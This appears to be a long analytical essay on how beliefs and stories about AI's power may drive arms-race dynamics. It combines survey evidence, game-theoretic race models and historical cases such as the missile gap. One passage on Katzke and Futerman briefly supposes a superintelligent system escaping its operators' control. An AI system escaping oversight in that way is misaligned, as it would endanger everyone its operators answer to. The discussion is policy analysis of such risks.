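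In early 2017 almost none of Congress's tweets about AI mentioned competition, and by the end of 2019 about a quarter did. The public's tweets don't seem to have driven this increase. Schiff suggests that lawmakers may have been listening to geopolitical and military experts instead. If he is right, the idea of an AI race reached Congress through specialists, and changing the public's mind about it might do little. But members of Congress posted only 187 tweets about competition in those three years, so a modest influence from the public would have been hard to detect.

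Schiff also warns against treating the links as causal, because the same event could have prompted both voters and lawmakers to tweet. People who use the hashtag #AI aren't typical voters. The absolute numbers are also small, with a surge of public interest associated with one or two extra tweets a week from all of Congress.

### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 changed what millions of people believed about AI's power. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues happened to have surveyed 524 elected officials from US counties, towns and townships a few months earlier, and they asked 504 officials the same questions in May and June 2023 (*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, 2025). The Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker concerned with catastrophic risks, paid for the survey.

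The share of officials who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. It rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. Officials also became more pessimistic about AI's overall effect on the country up to 2100. In 2022, 37% expected a positive effect and 35% a negative one. A year later, 22% expected a positive effect and 55% a negative one.

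Hatz and colleagues found no significant change in what officials expected AI to do to jobs, surveillance or the risk of war between great powers by 2050. Officials had become more supportive of regulation in general, but their support for particular policies didn't change significantly.

The survey can't isolate ChatGPT's effect. The researchers drew a new sample for the second wave, so they couldn't follow individuals, and they acknowledge that other events in the same months may have contributed. Even if ChatGPT caused the change, officials were responding to a product they could try for themselves as well as to stories about it.

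The survey also included a small experiment. Before the question about AI's effect up to 2100, a random group of officials read that some children born in their community today might still be alive in that year. This made no significant difference to their answers. The estimated effect was 0.12 points on a five-point scale (95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.27), so the reminder may have made officials slightly more optimistic or had no effect. One sentence about the distant future, without a villain or a remedy, is a very weak story, so we can infer little from this result about the effects of stronger ones.

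The survey also found that Republicans and Democrats had similar expectations about most of AI's risks and benefits, but Democrats were consistently more willing to regulate. Two officials can therefore agree about what AI will do but disagree about whether to regulate it, because one distrusts regulation in general. A story that changes beliefs about AI's power may not change policy if party loyalties matter more.

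Those loyalties have probably grown stronger since. Jacobson and colleagues combined their survey of legislators with case studies of state laws passed between 2019 and 2022, and found broad support for AI policy in both parties. They attribute this partly to the novelty of the issue, which was not yet associated with either party, and to legislators' respect for non-partisan experts. The agreement weakened as lobbying became more coordinated and AI became linked to issues that already divided the parties. The equal interest in ethics and competition that Schiff and Schiff found in 2021 may be specific to that earlier period.

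### What researchers have not varied

These studies measured clicks, stated opinions, public positions and tweets. None required an official to give anything up, but real decisions about a technology usually do. A minister who funds a military AI programme has less money for other things, and one who delays a new model has to deal with objections from the company that built it.

The experiments also didn't vary what people believed about control. None had one group read that operators could make an AI system do what they intended and another read that they couldn't (control of operation), and none had a group read that spies would soon steal the system (control of possession). GovAI did ask about one aspect of control of direction, whether the United States and China could cooperate on AI. On average, respondents saw a 48% chance of cooperation on making AI systems safe and aligned with human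 values, and a 40% chance on preventing surveillance that violates privacy. But the researchers only measured these beliefs and didn't change them to see whether people who expected cooperation to work would become less willing to race.

A better experiment would give military officers or officials different descriptions of the same AI system. One version might say that the system gives its owner a decisive strategic advantage, and another that it makes logistics 5% cheaper. The experiment would also independently vary whether operators can control the system, whether rivals can copy it and how far ahead those rivals are. Participants would then divide a fixed budget between faster development and safety testing. This could show whether exaggerating a technology's power encourages racing by itself, or only among people who also believe they can control the technology.

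Finding enough national policymakers for an experiment would be difficult. Schiff and Schiff chose state legislators partly because there were enough of them for a statistical analysis. Congress has only 535 voting members, and the group that decides on a country's military AI is much smaller.

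## Why can belief in a decisive technology start a race?

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It can show how beliefs about power and control would combine in a government that thought them through, which the experiments so far have not done. It can also identify beliefs that would lead a sensible government into a race it would rather avoid, though it can't reveal what any real government thought.

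### The security dilemma

No authority stands above states to enforce their agreements. The political scientist Robert Jervis, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), argues that a policy that benefits everyone if others cooperate may therefore bring disaster if they don't. Because states know this, they can all end up worse off than necessary, even if each is satisfied with what it has. Jervis uses Rousseau's example of a stag hunt, in which hunters who work together can trap a stag and eat well. If one of them runs off after a rabbit, the others go hungry, so each hunter must decide how far he trusts the rest.

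This explanation does not require any country to have hostile intentions. In Jervis's account, the security dilemma is less severe when defending is easier than attacking and when states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. The second condition is hard to meet with AI. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, broadly agree that traditional arms control suits AGI poorly. Two of the contributors, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, explain that AI's civilian and military applications are often functionally identical, so an inspector would need deep access to a country's military and economic secrets to tell them apart.

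### A worked game

Suppose two states are developing the same technology, and each chooses to be either Careful or Fast. If they make the same choice, each has a 0.5 chance of winning a prize worth V. If only one is Fast, it wins with probability 0.8. A Careful winner never causes a disaster, but a Fast winner causes one with probability p, in which case there is no prize and each state loses 100. The numbers are invented, but the reasoning would be the same with others.

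A state that goes Fast against a Careful rival wins 80% of the time. When it wins, it collects V with probability 1 − p and loses 100 with probability p, so its expected payoff is 0.8(1 − p)V − 80p. The other payoffs are calculated the same way.

| This state | Its rival | Expected payoff to this state | V = 20, p = 0.1 | V = 50, p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 0.5V | 10 | 25 |
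| Fast | Careful | 0.8(1 − p)V − 80p | 6.4 | 28 |
| Careful | Fast | 0.2V − 80p | −4 | 2 |
| Fast | Fast | 0.5(1 − p)V − 100p | −1 | 12.5 |

Against a Careful rival, Fast is better when 0.8(1 − p)V − 80p is more than 0.5V, or V > 80p / (0.3 − 0.8p). Against a Fast rival, Fast is better when 0.5(1 − p)V − 100p is more than 0.2V − 80p, or V > 20p / (0.3 − 0.5p). The second threshold is lower because a racing rival has already created most of the danger, so joining in adds little to it.

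| Best choice | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Careful, whatever the rival does | V below 8 | V below 40 |
| Fast only if the rival is likely enough to go Fast | V from 8 to about 36 | V from 40 to 400 |
| Fast, whatever the rival does | V above about 36 | V above 400 |

The middle row is Rousseau's stag hunt, which game theorists also call a trust dilemma. Both states will be careful if they trust each other and race if they don't. The bottom row is a prisoner's dilemma, where each state does better by racing no matter what the other does. In every row, each state is worse off by p(0.5V + 100) when both race than when both are careful, so a bigger prize makes a race more wasteful as well as more likely.

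### What a story can change

The game depends on the technology's perceived power (V), a government's belief about how often haste ends in disaster (p), and its guess about what its rival will choose. The government can't look up any of these as facts, so a story can change any of them.

When p = 0.1 and V = 20, a state will go Fast only if it thinks the chance of its rival doing so is above about 55%. If it hears a story and comes to believe the prize is worth 30, a 20% chance is enough. A suspicion that was too weak to justify racing now justifies it, even though the state has no new evidence about its rival. The rival may have heard the same story and made the same calculation, which gives each side more reason to suspect the other.

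The story can also be wrong. Suppose both states race because they believe V is 40, but its true value is 5. Each then has an expected payoff of −7.75, compared with 2.5 if both had been cautious.

A story about danger discourages racing, at least if both sides apply it to themselves. At V = 30, raising p from 0.1 to 0.3 makes Careful the best choice whatever the rival does. But governments often believe that the danger comes from the other side's recklessness. If a state puts its own risk at 10% and its rival's at 30%, Fast is the better reply to a Fast rival even when the prize is worth nothing. Racing then has an expected payoff of −20, compared with −24 for holding back, because winning keeps the technology out of more dangerous hands. "We must get there first because they will be careless" is therefore a coherent argument for racing, and a warning about AI safety can supply its premise.

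Fear of losing strengthens the motive to race. The example so far has assumed that the loser only misses the prize. If defeat by a rival also subtracts 20 from the loser's payoff, then at V = 20 and p = 0.1 Fast becomes the best choice whatever the rival does, and the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Claims that a technology will give its owner a decisive strategic advantage raise both the value of winning and the harm from losing.

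Doubt about control of operation raises p, and doubt about control of possession lowers V. Confidence in control of direction makes it easier to expect the rival to be careful.

Making Fast safer can raise or lower the chance of disaster, depending on whether the states were already racing. At V = 50 and p = 0.3, two states that trust each other will both go Careful, and there is no disaster. If engineers reduce p to 0.1, both states will go Fast, and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 10%. If both states were already going Fast at p = 0.3, the same improvement cuts the chance from 30% to 10%.

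### Enmity and information in the published models

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which safety is a matter of degree. Each of n teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score wins and avoids disaster with a probability equal to its safety. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, and a disaster at 0. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, capability matters more than cutting corners on safety.

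If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and full enmity (e = 1), the safety level is 0.5, so the race ends in disaster half the time. With five teams, it ends in disaster 80% of the time. Halving the enmity between the original two teams removes the risk. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust and merging projects, both of which become harder when people believe a story about an implacable enemy.

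Their more surprising result is that more information can increase the risk. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 2, the calculated risk is zero when nobody knows any capability, 33% when each team knows its own and 42% when everyone knows everything. A team that finds out it is weak has a reason to gamble, and so do two teams that find out they are level. Armstrong and colleagues concede that it sounds odd for a team not to know its own capability, but they thought this assumption fitted AI research in 2013, when organisations knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. It probably fits less well now that companies can measure progress from one model to the next.

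In that model the top score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck through a quantity called decisiveness, or m, which is how much a lead in performance improves the chance of winning. This differs from a decisive strategic advantage, which describes what the winner gets. Under the paper's formula, a state with a performance lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time at m = 1 and 88% of the time at m = 10. Higher decisiveness usually makes the race more dangerous, because a state that skimps on safety can be more confident of gaining from it.

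Whether it is safer for states to see each other's capabilities depends on how much luck affects who wins. States that can see they are far apart may take fewer risks, because the laggard has little to gain from gambling and the leader has room to be careful. States that can see they are close may cut corners on safety to win. In the simulations of Emery-Xu and colleagues, with enmity at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than secrecy when m is below 6 and more dangerous when m is above 6, where luck matters less. In the extreme case, where the best performer always wins, a leader's safety equals its lead in capability divided by enmity. With enmity at 0.9, a leader ahead by 0.9 takes no risks, while one ahead by 0.1 chooses a safety level of 0.11, and its victory ends in disaster 89% of the time.

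So a trustworthy public comparison of American and Chinese AI could ease the race if one side were far ahead, but intensify it if the two were close. Two contributors to the 2025 collection disagree about whether a faster race would be more dangerous. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period of ambiguity before AGI, and that a faster, more transparent race might be steadier. Miles Brundage thinks the speed itself is the danger because it leads companies and countries to cut corners. Transparency would help Kreps's case most if one side were clearly ahead, but the race she describes could easily be close.

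Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with historical cases. President Eisenhower had given little priority to the speed of America's satellite programme before the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957. Four months later, the United States had a satellite in orbit. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret and did not set off a race. The researchers also cite Soviet boasts about missiles, though a boast without proof is a different kind of information from a launch. These cases do not test the model, because the researchers picked one to fit each combination of secrecy and distance. South Africa's neighbours, for example, could hardly have joined a nuclear race even if they had known about the weapons.

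A state's belief that a technology will be decisive may also rise with its confidence in rapid progress. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the American government could forecast the remaining time fairly accurately, and it spent heavily. The war with Germany would explain much of that spending even without that confidence. Still, claiming that a breakthrough is certain and close could make cutting corners look more worthwhile than admitting that nobody knows which approach will work.

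Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress may add needless risk. Their example was the excitement over large language models, which they contrasted with expert forecasts that human-level AI was decades away. But many experts now expect AGI within a decade, according to Rendall and colleagues, so the example mainly shows how hard it is to recognise hype at the time.

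Both models assume that everyone knows how decisive the race is and how bad it would be to lose. They therefore leave out mistaken beliefs about either, which are the mistakes that matter most for the effect of stories. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention an extension in which states have private beliefs about decisiveness. A state that thinks a small lead hardly matters might still cut corners if it believed its rival thought otherwise. An exaggerated story could therefore start a race between two governments even if both privately doubted it.

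### Is a race to superintelligence self-defeating?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the assumptions of people who want the United States to race to build superintelligence, but argue that they are reasons not to race. These people assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. If these assumptions hold, Katzke and Futerman argue, a race would bring three dangers.

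War is the most immediate danger. To be decisive, superintelligence would have to overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent, so a rival that understood this would have reason to attack the project before it finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this. The rival might not understand what superintelligence means, but then it isn't racing and there is no need to beat it. America might keep its progress secret, which is unlikely given the size of the data centres it would need. Or the rival might think it could win, in which case the race is close and America doesn't have the comfortable lead that was supposed to give it time for safety.

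The next danger is losing control of the system. Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumption of a decisive advantage makes this both worse and more likely, though they don't estimate how likely it is. A system that could defeat the armed forces of a great power would be a mortal threat if it escaped its operators. Only a very rapid jump in capability would be decisive, since rivals could match a gradual one. Such a jump would leave little time to develop methods of control.

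The few people who controlled a superintelligence would also have an overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens, so an American victory in the race could end the liberal democracy it was meant to defend.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer that nobody build superintelligence and would build it only if it expected others to. The worked game partly supports this conclusion. Its thresholds rise in proportion to the loss from disaster, so nothing changes if a more decisive technology multiplies both the prize and that loss by ten. If the technology also raises p to 0.375 or more, no prize is large enough to make going Fast against a Careful rival worthwhile.

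But their conclusion depends on what cooperation means. For Katzke and Futerman, it means that nobody builds superintelligence, so nobody loses. If it only means that both states build it more slowly, one of them still gets there first. A state that considers defeat as bad as disaster would then go Fast at any p below 0.375, whatever its rival did. So a promise to develop the technology carefully might be much harder to keep than a promise not to develop it at all. Their conclusion also depends on the assumption that states mainly want to survive, since a government that wants dominance for its own sake might be willing to race alone.

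Some critics doubt that a decisive advantage is possible. In the 2025 collection, James Fearon argues that not even AGI could guarantee a disarming first strike, because the defender can use decoys and other countermeasures and the attacker can't rehearse the strike under real conditions. Mateusz, in a critique of the race for the think tank Convergence Analysis, points out that America was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan and still failed. If neither side can achieve dominance, racing for it could leave both with more dangerous arsenals and a standoff like the Cold War. Still, Karl Mueller, also in the collection, observes that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, so they might attack because they fear a first strike that is actually impossible.

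The three risks Rendall and colleagues describe are losing the race, war and loss of control. They are less certain about war than Katzke and Futerman. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a nuclear power attacking another over apparently harmless research. But the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so both sides could enter a crisis expecting to win. In this account, disbelief in AI's power makes a preventive war less likely but also leaves governments complacent about losing control.

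On loss of control, Rendall and colleagues argue that a race would take time, money and people away from alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals its designers intend. A race would also encourage secrecy and make joint research harder. They add that talk of a race could push China into one even if it isn't racing now.

### What if the rival will race anyway?

The strongest reply is that restraint by one side may only give the other the lead. At V = 20 and p = 0.1, a Careful state facing a Fast rival wins only 20% of the time, when it could have had an even chance, while the chance of a disaster falls only from 10% to 8%. The state gives up much of its chance of winning for a small gain in safety, and this looks even worse if the rival is the more reckless of the two. Katzke and Futerman imagine an America that sees a 10% chance of losing control of its superintelligence and a 20%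 chance that China will build one if America doesn't. If America considers Chinese dominance as bad as loss of control, it will build.

Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, argues that great powers always face the security dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete. If he is right, great powers will rarely reach the co-operative outcome of the stag hunt, even though it is possible in theory.

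Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has argued that racing could even be the safer course, because a country with a healthy lead can use part of it to work on safety. Both models give this some support, since a leader with a large, visible lead chooses high safety. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study published by GovAI, similarly concludes that a weak laggard won't use a risky technology unless it catches up. But these models assume the gap already exists, and a country that races to create one may provoke its rival into closing it. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that Washington would use its lead to work on safety, given how little concern the Trump administration has shown for alignment.

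Whether the reply is right that the other side will race "anyway" depends on V in the worked game. If V is below 8, a rival's racing is no reason to race. Between 8 and 36, the rival's choice depends on what it expects, so a government that announces that the other side will race regardless could cause it to do so. In that range, whether China is racing has to be settled by intelligence and evidence. Above 36, both sides will race whatever they expect of each other, and good intentions won't prevent it.

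Even then, the two states could agree to inspections. Suppose each promises to go Careful, but will switch to Fast if it catches the other cheating in time to restore even odds. At V = 50 and p = 0.1, a cheat gets 28 if nobody notices and 12.5 if the rival responds, compared with 25 for keeping the promise. A 20% chance of being caught in time would be enough to make cheating unattractive. At V = 200, the chance would have to be about 64%. Verification therefore need not be perfect, as Katzke and Futerman argue, but it has to be more reliable when both sides believe the technology is more powerful.

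## Have exaggerated threats driven arms build-ups before?

A government deciding whether to race can misjudge what its rival is doing. During the Second World War, American scientists thought they were racing Germany to an atomic bomb. In the late 1950s, many American officials thought the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in long-range missiles. Neither rival was doing what the Americans feared. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) uses both episodes to warn against mistaken "sprints" for new weapons. The article borrows the political scientist Charles Glaser's term "suboptimal arming", which means a build-up poorly matched to a state's security environment.

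A forecast that fitted the evidence available at the time isn't threat inflation, even if it later proves wrong. Brito and Watkins (2012), writing about cybersecurity, compare the urgency of a warning with what "a disinterested analysis would justify". But disinterested analysts are hard to find, and the people who knew most about German physics or Soviet rockets usually needed funding for their own programmes.

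### The German atomic bomb

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted mainly by the physicist Leo Szilard, telling President Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible. It added that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. Roosevelt set up a committee, whose first grant for experiments was $6,000.

Fear of a German atomic bomb peaked in mid-1942. That June, Arthur Compton, who ran atomic research at the University of Chicago, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they could be expected to drop atomic bombs in 1943, a year before America's would be ready. Compton had no access to intelligence about Germany. He assumed that German physicists were as able as his own colleagues and had started at least as early. This was reasonable, because the two countries had been in similar positions until then.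 The assumption also suited him, because he wanted more money and people for the American project.

Meanwhile, Germany was giving up the race to build a bomb. According to Belfield and Ruhl, Hitler decided against a crash programme in June 1942, after his armaments chief and the physicists concluded that a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war. German scientists kept working on reactors, but according to the Nuclear Museum, Germany never turned this research into an industrial programme like America's Manhattan Project.

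Fear of a German bomb explains the early start of the American project better than its enormous scale. The fear clearly motivated Szilard and Einstein, and it persuaded other scientists to join. But Roosevelt heard about the German danger in 1939 and spent almost nothing in response. By 1942 physicists were confident of success and America was at war, which would have made a strong case for the project even if everyone had known that Germany wasn't competing.

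Belfield and Ruhl argue that better intelligence in 1942 could have reduced the need for the Manhattan Project, delayed nuclear weapons and freed 0.4% of America's 1944 GDP for other war production. They also accept that the scientists were right to press ahead given how little they knew.

America's rush to build an atomic bomb didn't provoke Germany to do the same, and secrecy may be part of the reason. Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, explains that much of the project's secrecy was meant to keep Germany from learning about it. But he doesn't consider Germany's failure to build a bomb strong evidence that the secrecy worked, because the Germans might have heard about the project and not believed it. Soviet spies did find out, and Belfield and Ruhl think the secrets they stole allowed the Soviet Union to build its own bomb much sooner. The United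 States may therefore have hastened an arms race with the Soviet Union by trying to win a race with Germany that didn't exist.

The fear of a German bomb faded well before the American one was ready. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he could not accept this as final while reports about German uranium remained unexplained. In February, Secretary of War Henry Stimson told a few members of Congress that the United States was probably in a race, but by June he was describing the race in the past tense.

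In November 1944, an American team searching captured laboratories found documents in Strasbourg that its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, later called "irrefutable" evidence that Germany had no atomic weapons. The US Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* recounts that this was eight months before the first American test. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist who left the Los Alamos laboratory once it was clear that there was no race.

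Work continued partly because Groves wanted to know for certain that Germany had no bomb project, and almost nothing short of its surrender could have told him so. The project had also acquired other purposes, since America was still fighting Japan and a monopoly on the bomb promised advantages after the war. Vannevar Bush, Roosevelt's science adviser, had told the president in 1943 that the emphasis of the work would shift if the target were Japan. By late 1944 the government had built the factories and spent most of the money, so finishing was cheap compared with starting. The United States had begun the project to guard against a German bomb, but it used the weapon on Japan, which had no atomic bomb.

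### The bomber gap and the missile gap

After a Soviet air show in 1955, American intelligence forecast that the Soviet Union would have several hundred heavy bombers by the end of the decade. In 1956 Congress gave the Air Force more money for bombers than President Eisenhower had requested. American U-2 spy planes began flying over the Soviet Union that summer and photographed far fewer bombers than expected. By the autumn of 1961, the Soviet Union had about 150 heavy bombers, some of which it would have needed as tankers, while the United States planned to have 630 (McNamara, in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*).

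Attention had already moved to intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can carry nuclear warheads between continents. The Soviet Union announced a successful ICBM test in August 1957 and launched the first satellite two months later. In February 1959, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, claimed that his country was mass-producing ICBMs. According to *Closing the Missile Gap*, a declassified CIA history (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a CIA paper that June treated the claim as fact.

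The history compares the intelligence agencies' February 1960 forecasts of Soviet ICBM launchers with what later analysis found.

| Date | Actual number | Forecast by the agencies jointly | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The joint forecast for mid-1961 was between 35 and 50 times too high. The Air Force's forecast for that date fell inside the joint range, though people often blame the Air Force for the missile gap. In WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, Robert McNamara, who became defence secretary in 1961, recalls that the Air Force honestly misread the data and that his view matched the CIA's. Yet in 1960 the CIA expected 150 Soviet missiles on launchers by mid-1961, compared with 200 for the Air Force and 50 for the Army and Navy (*Briefing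 Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961)), so the CIA's forecast was much closer to the Air Force's than to the actual number.

The analysts did have evidence against a large, rapid Soviet missile build-up. In August 1959 a panel of outside experts found that there had been only 25 Soviet missile tests, not the 30 to 40 it had expected by then, so it concluded that the programme was "deliberate" and not a crash effort. In early 1960 a working group went through about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only one, the test range at Tyuratam. CIA analysts also worked out that a force of 500 missiles would take hundreds of thousands of construction workers, who would be hard to hide.

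But the U-2 had not covered large parts of the Soviet Union, and the Air Force concluded that American intelligence was missing the launch sites. Groves had treated the lack of evidence for a German bomb in much the same way. When an analyst would reach the same conclusion whether or not the weapons were found, the forecast depends on what the analyst already believed about the enemy.

Influential senators, including Lyndon Johnson and John F. Kennedy, often supported Air Force generals who challenged Eisenhower's defence policy. In 1959 the defence secretary told Congress that the Soviet Union could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. A year later his successor said there was no missile gap, because the intelligence agencies were now estimating what the Soviets would probably build rather than what they could build. Johnson demanded to know why the "yardstick" had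 changed.

By August 1960 the agencies could no longer agree on a single forecast. For mid-1963, the CIA's director favoured 400 missiles, the Air Force 700, and the Army and Navy 200. The document had 36 dissenting footnotes, which Parkinson and Potter say supported the services' short-term interests. The Air Force, which would operate America's own ICBMs, gave the highest figure, and the services competing with it for money gave the lowest. The Army and Navy were closest, but even their figure was more than double the actual number.

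Satellite photographs settled the argument over the missile gap. In May 1960, Soviet forces shot down a U-2 on a flight to photograph sites that included two of the suspected missile complexes, and U-2 flights over the Soviet Union ended. That August, an American satellite returned the first usable pictures of the country from space. In spring 1961, Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the CIA and Britain, told his handlers that the missile gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev wanted to give the impression of a huge programme that barely existed. Analysts then identified two real launch complexes in satellite photographs taken in June and July, and could see that there was little else.

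On 21 September 1961 the agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers able to hit the United States. The estimate, published as the US State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), also records the Air Force's dissenting figure of about 50. Belfield and Ruhl quote a memoir by the former official Daniel Ellsberg, who remembered the estimate as "exactly four" missiles. Later analysis supports that number, but it isn't in the estimate's conclusions. In any case the gap favoured the United States, which had 42 ICBMs in mid-1961 and another 80 missiles on submarines.

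The same estimate forecast 75 to 125 Soviet launchers by mid-1963, while the Air Force expected about 250. The actual number was 91. The agencies had become much better at forecasting within 19 months, mainly because they could now see the launchers.

This remedy may work less well for software, because a satellite can photograph a data centre but not the abilities of the model running inside it. Belfield and Ruhl cite the AI expert Missy Cummings, who warns that countries can fake advances in AI fairly easily and that rivals might then spend heavily to match abilities nobody has. Khrushchev kept up a similar bluff about missiles for about two years, even though missiles need concrete launch pads.

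### Why America kept building missiles

Shortly after taking office in 1961, while the missile gap was still in dispute, President Kennedy added 150 Minuteman missiles (three squadrons) to the planned force. He paid for them partly by dropping two squadrons of an older missile and postponing a mobile version of Minuteman, as an Air Force general told Congress in *Missile Hearings* (1961).

McNamara's decision that autumn was more revealing, because he already knew that the Soviet force was small. His draft memorandum put it at 25 to 50 launchers, but he still recommended that the United States have 1,000 Minuteman missiles by mid-1967, 100 of them mobile, and 656 Polaris missiles on submarines. By the end of 1967, the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles on alert, according to the National Park Service's *Backbone of the US Nuclear Arsenal*. It also had 656 Polaris launchers, according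 to *Mutual Deterrence*, McNamara's 1967 speech in San Francisco. This was the force he had recommended after the missile gap had disappeared, except that all the Minuteman missiles were in fixed silos.

McNamara justified the build-up by pointing to future Soviet forces. The most likely Soviet force projected for mid-1964 was 200 to 400 ICBMs, but the Air Force thought it might be about 850. He wanted enough American missiles to survive a surprise attack that the United States could strike Soviet bases in return and still destroy Soviet cities with those held in reserve. The number required depended on how many missiles the Soviets built, so he planned for unfavourable cases. In the 1967 speech he still maintained that security required assuming the "worst plausible case". He also conceded that year that the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about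 Soviet plans.

Planning for bad cases doesn't fully explain the number, because insiders doubted that so many missiles were useful. Kennedy's military adviser Maxwell Taylor reported that the armed services thought the programme was too small, while several of the president's staff thought it was too big (Taylor, in *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy*). Two years later, the White House adviser Carl Kaysen seemed to believe that 950 Minutemen could do almost the same job as 1,200 (Smith, in *Memorandum from Maj. Smith to Bundy*).

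In December 1963 the budget director, Kermit Gordon, sent President Johnson calculations that with 950 Minuteman missiles the United States could expect to destroy 82% of Soviet industrial capacity in a war, and 90% with 1,400. Gordon reported a growing recognition that the forces were approaching the level where more missiles would "serve no useful purpose" (*Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson*). He thought Congress and the public might now accept a slower build-up if the president strongly supported it.

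The word "now" suggests that slowing down had been politically difficult before. Kennedy had spent years warning that America was behind, so if he had then cut the missile programme, he would have had to explain that the danger had never existed. The Air Force was also asking for far more missiles than McNamara was offering. It wanted 2,300 fixed Minutemen and 300 mobile ones by 1967, which made 1,000 look restrained. McNamara calculated that the forces the services wanted would cost about $10 billion more over five years than his own plan, but would destroy the same share of Soviet urban industry, 79%, in his middle scenario for 1967.

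The United States would probably have built a large missile force anyway, because the Soviet tests and the fear of a surprise attack were real. The false alarm probably made that force bigger and brought it sooner by raising the number of missiles that politicians and generals treated as normal. Belfield and Ruhl argue that the rush also did harm beyond the expense, because it hastened the arrival of ICBMs, which leave a president only minutes to decide how to respond to a warning of attack.

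### The Soviet build-up that analysts discounted

The German bomb and the missile gap are famous because the fears were wrong, so a list of such cases will suggest that fears of this kind are usually wrong. But in the 1960s the United States underestimated the Soviet missile programme.

In March 1963 the intelligence agencies saw no sign that the Soviet Union was trying to "outstrip or even match" the number of American intercontinental weapons, and expected it to offset American superiority by other means, such as missile defences (US State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963)). An October estimate, also published by the US State Department, forecast 250 to 350 Soviet ICBM launchers by mid-1965. A later forecast for the 1968 fiscal year was 514 to 582, which McNamara raised to between 600 and 700 (*Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President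 Johnson*). By September 1968 the Soviet Union had about 900, and by 1970 it had more land-based missiles than the United States.

Officials noticed the change at the time. McNamara had said that America's lead of three or four to one would last for the foreseeable future but later promised only a "substantial" advantage, as the press report *Russia Rushes ICBMs, U.S. Studies Own Pace* observed. A later government review, released by the National Security Archive, acknowledged that intelligence estimates had "not proven fully reliable" and that changes in weapon quality would probably be even harder to judge.

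This history offers a good argument to people who worry about complacency. After overestimating the number of Soviet missiles, American analysts underestimated it, perhaps because the earlier mistake had embarrassed them. A government that learned from the missile gap to distrust every alarm would have been badly prepared for the late 1960s. The Soviet Union also didn't match American restraint. It kept building land-based missiles after the United States stopped at about 1,000.

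The Soviets may, however, have been responding to America's build-up. According to the September 1961 estimate, Soviet goals would depend increasingly on military developments, including the growing number of protected American missile sites. McNamara wrote that autumn that the Soviet force would depend partly on American decisions. The 1963 estimate failed to predict the scale of the Soviet build-up, but it described the Soviet leaders as "far from willing" to accept inferiority. If they built 900 missiles because America had built 1,000, then America's mistaken belief in a Soviet lead helped cause the Soviet build-up through the security dilemma.

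The timing fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. The analysts of 1961 thought Soviet leaders already wanted several hundred launchers and were waiting for a less cumbersome missile. So some of the build-up would have happened whatever Washington did.

The underestimate also did less damage than one might expect. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles, Polaris submarines and about 600 long-range bombers, so a few hundred extra Soviet missiles could not disarm it. Part of that safety margin came from the earlier overestimate. A country without such a margin could suffer much more from underestimating a rival.

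### Warnings of catastrophic cyberattack

Since the early 1990s, American officials and commentators have warned of a "cyber-Pearl Harbor", a surprise attack on computer networks that would cripple the economy or the armed forces. In *Cyber Pearl Harbor*, Lawson and Middleton studied the language of this debate from 1991 to 2016. They found that participants typically compared cybersecurity to war and focused on disasters involving critical infrastructure, which were supposedly always imminent.

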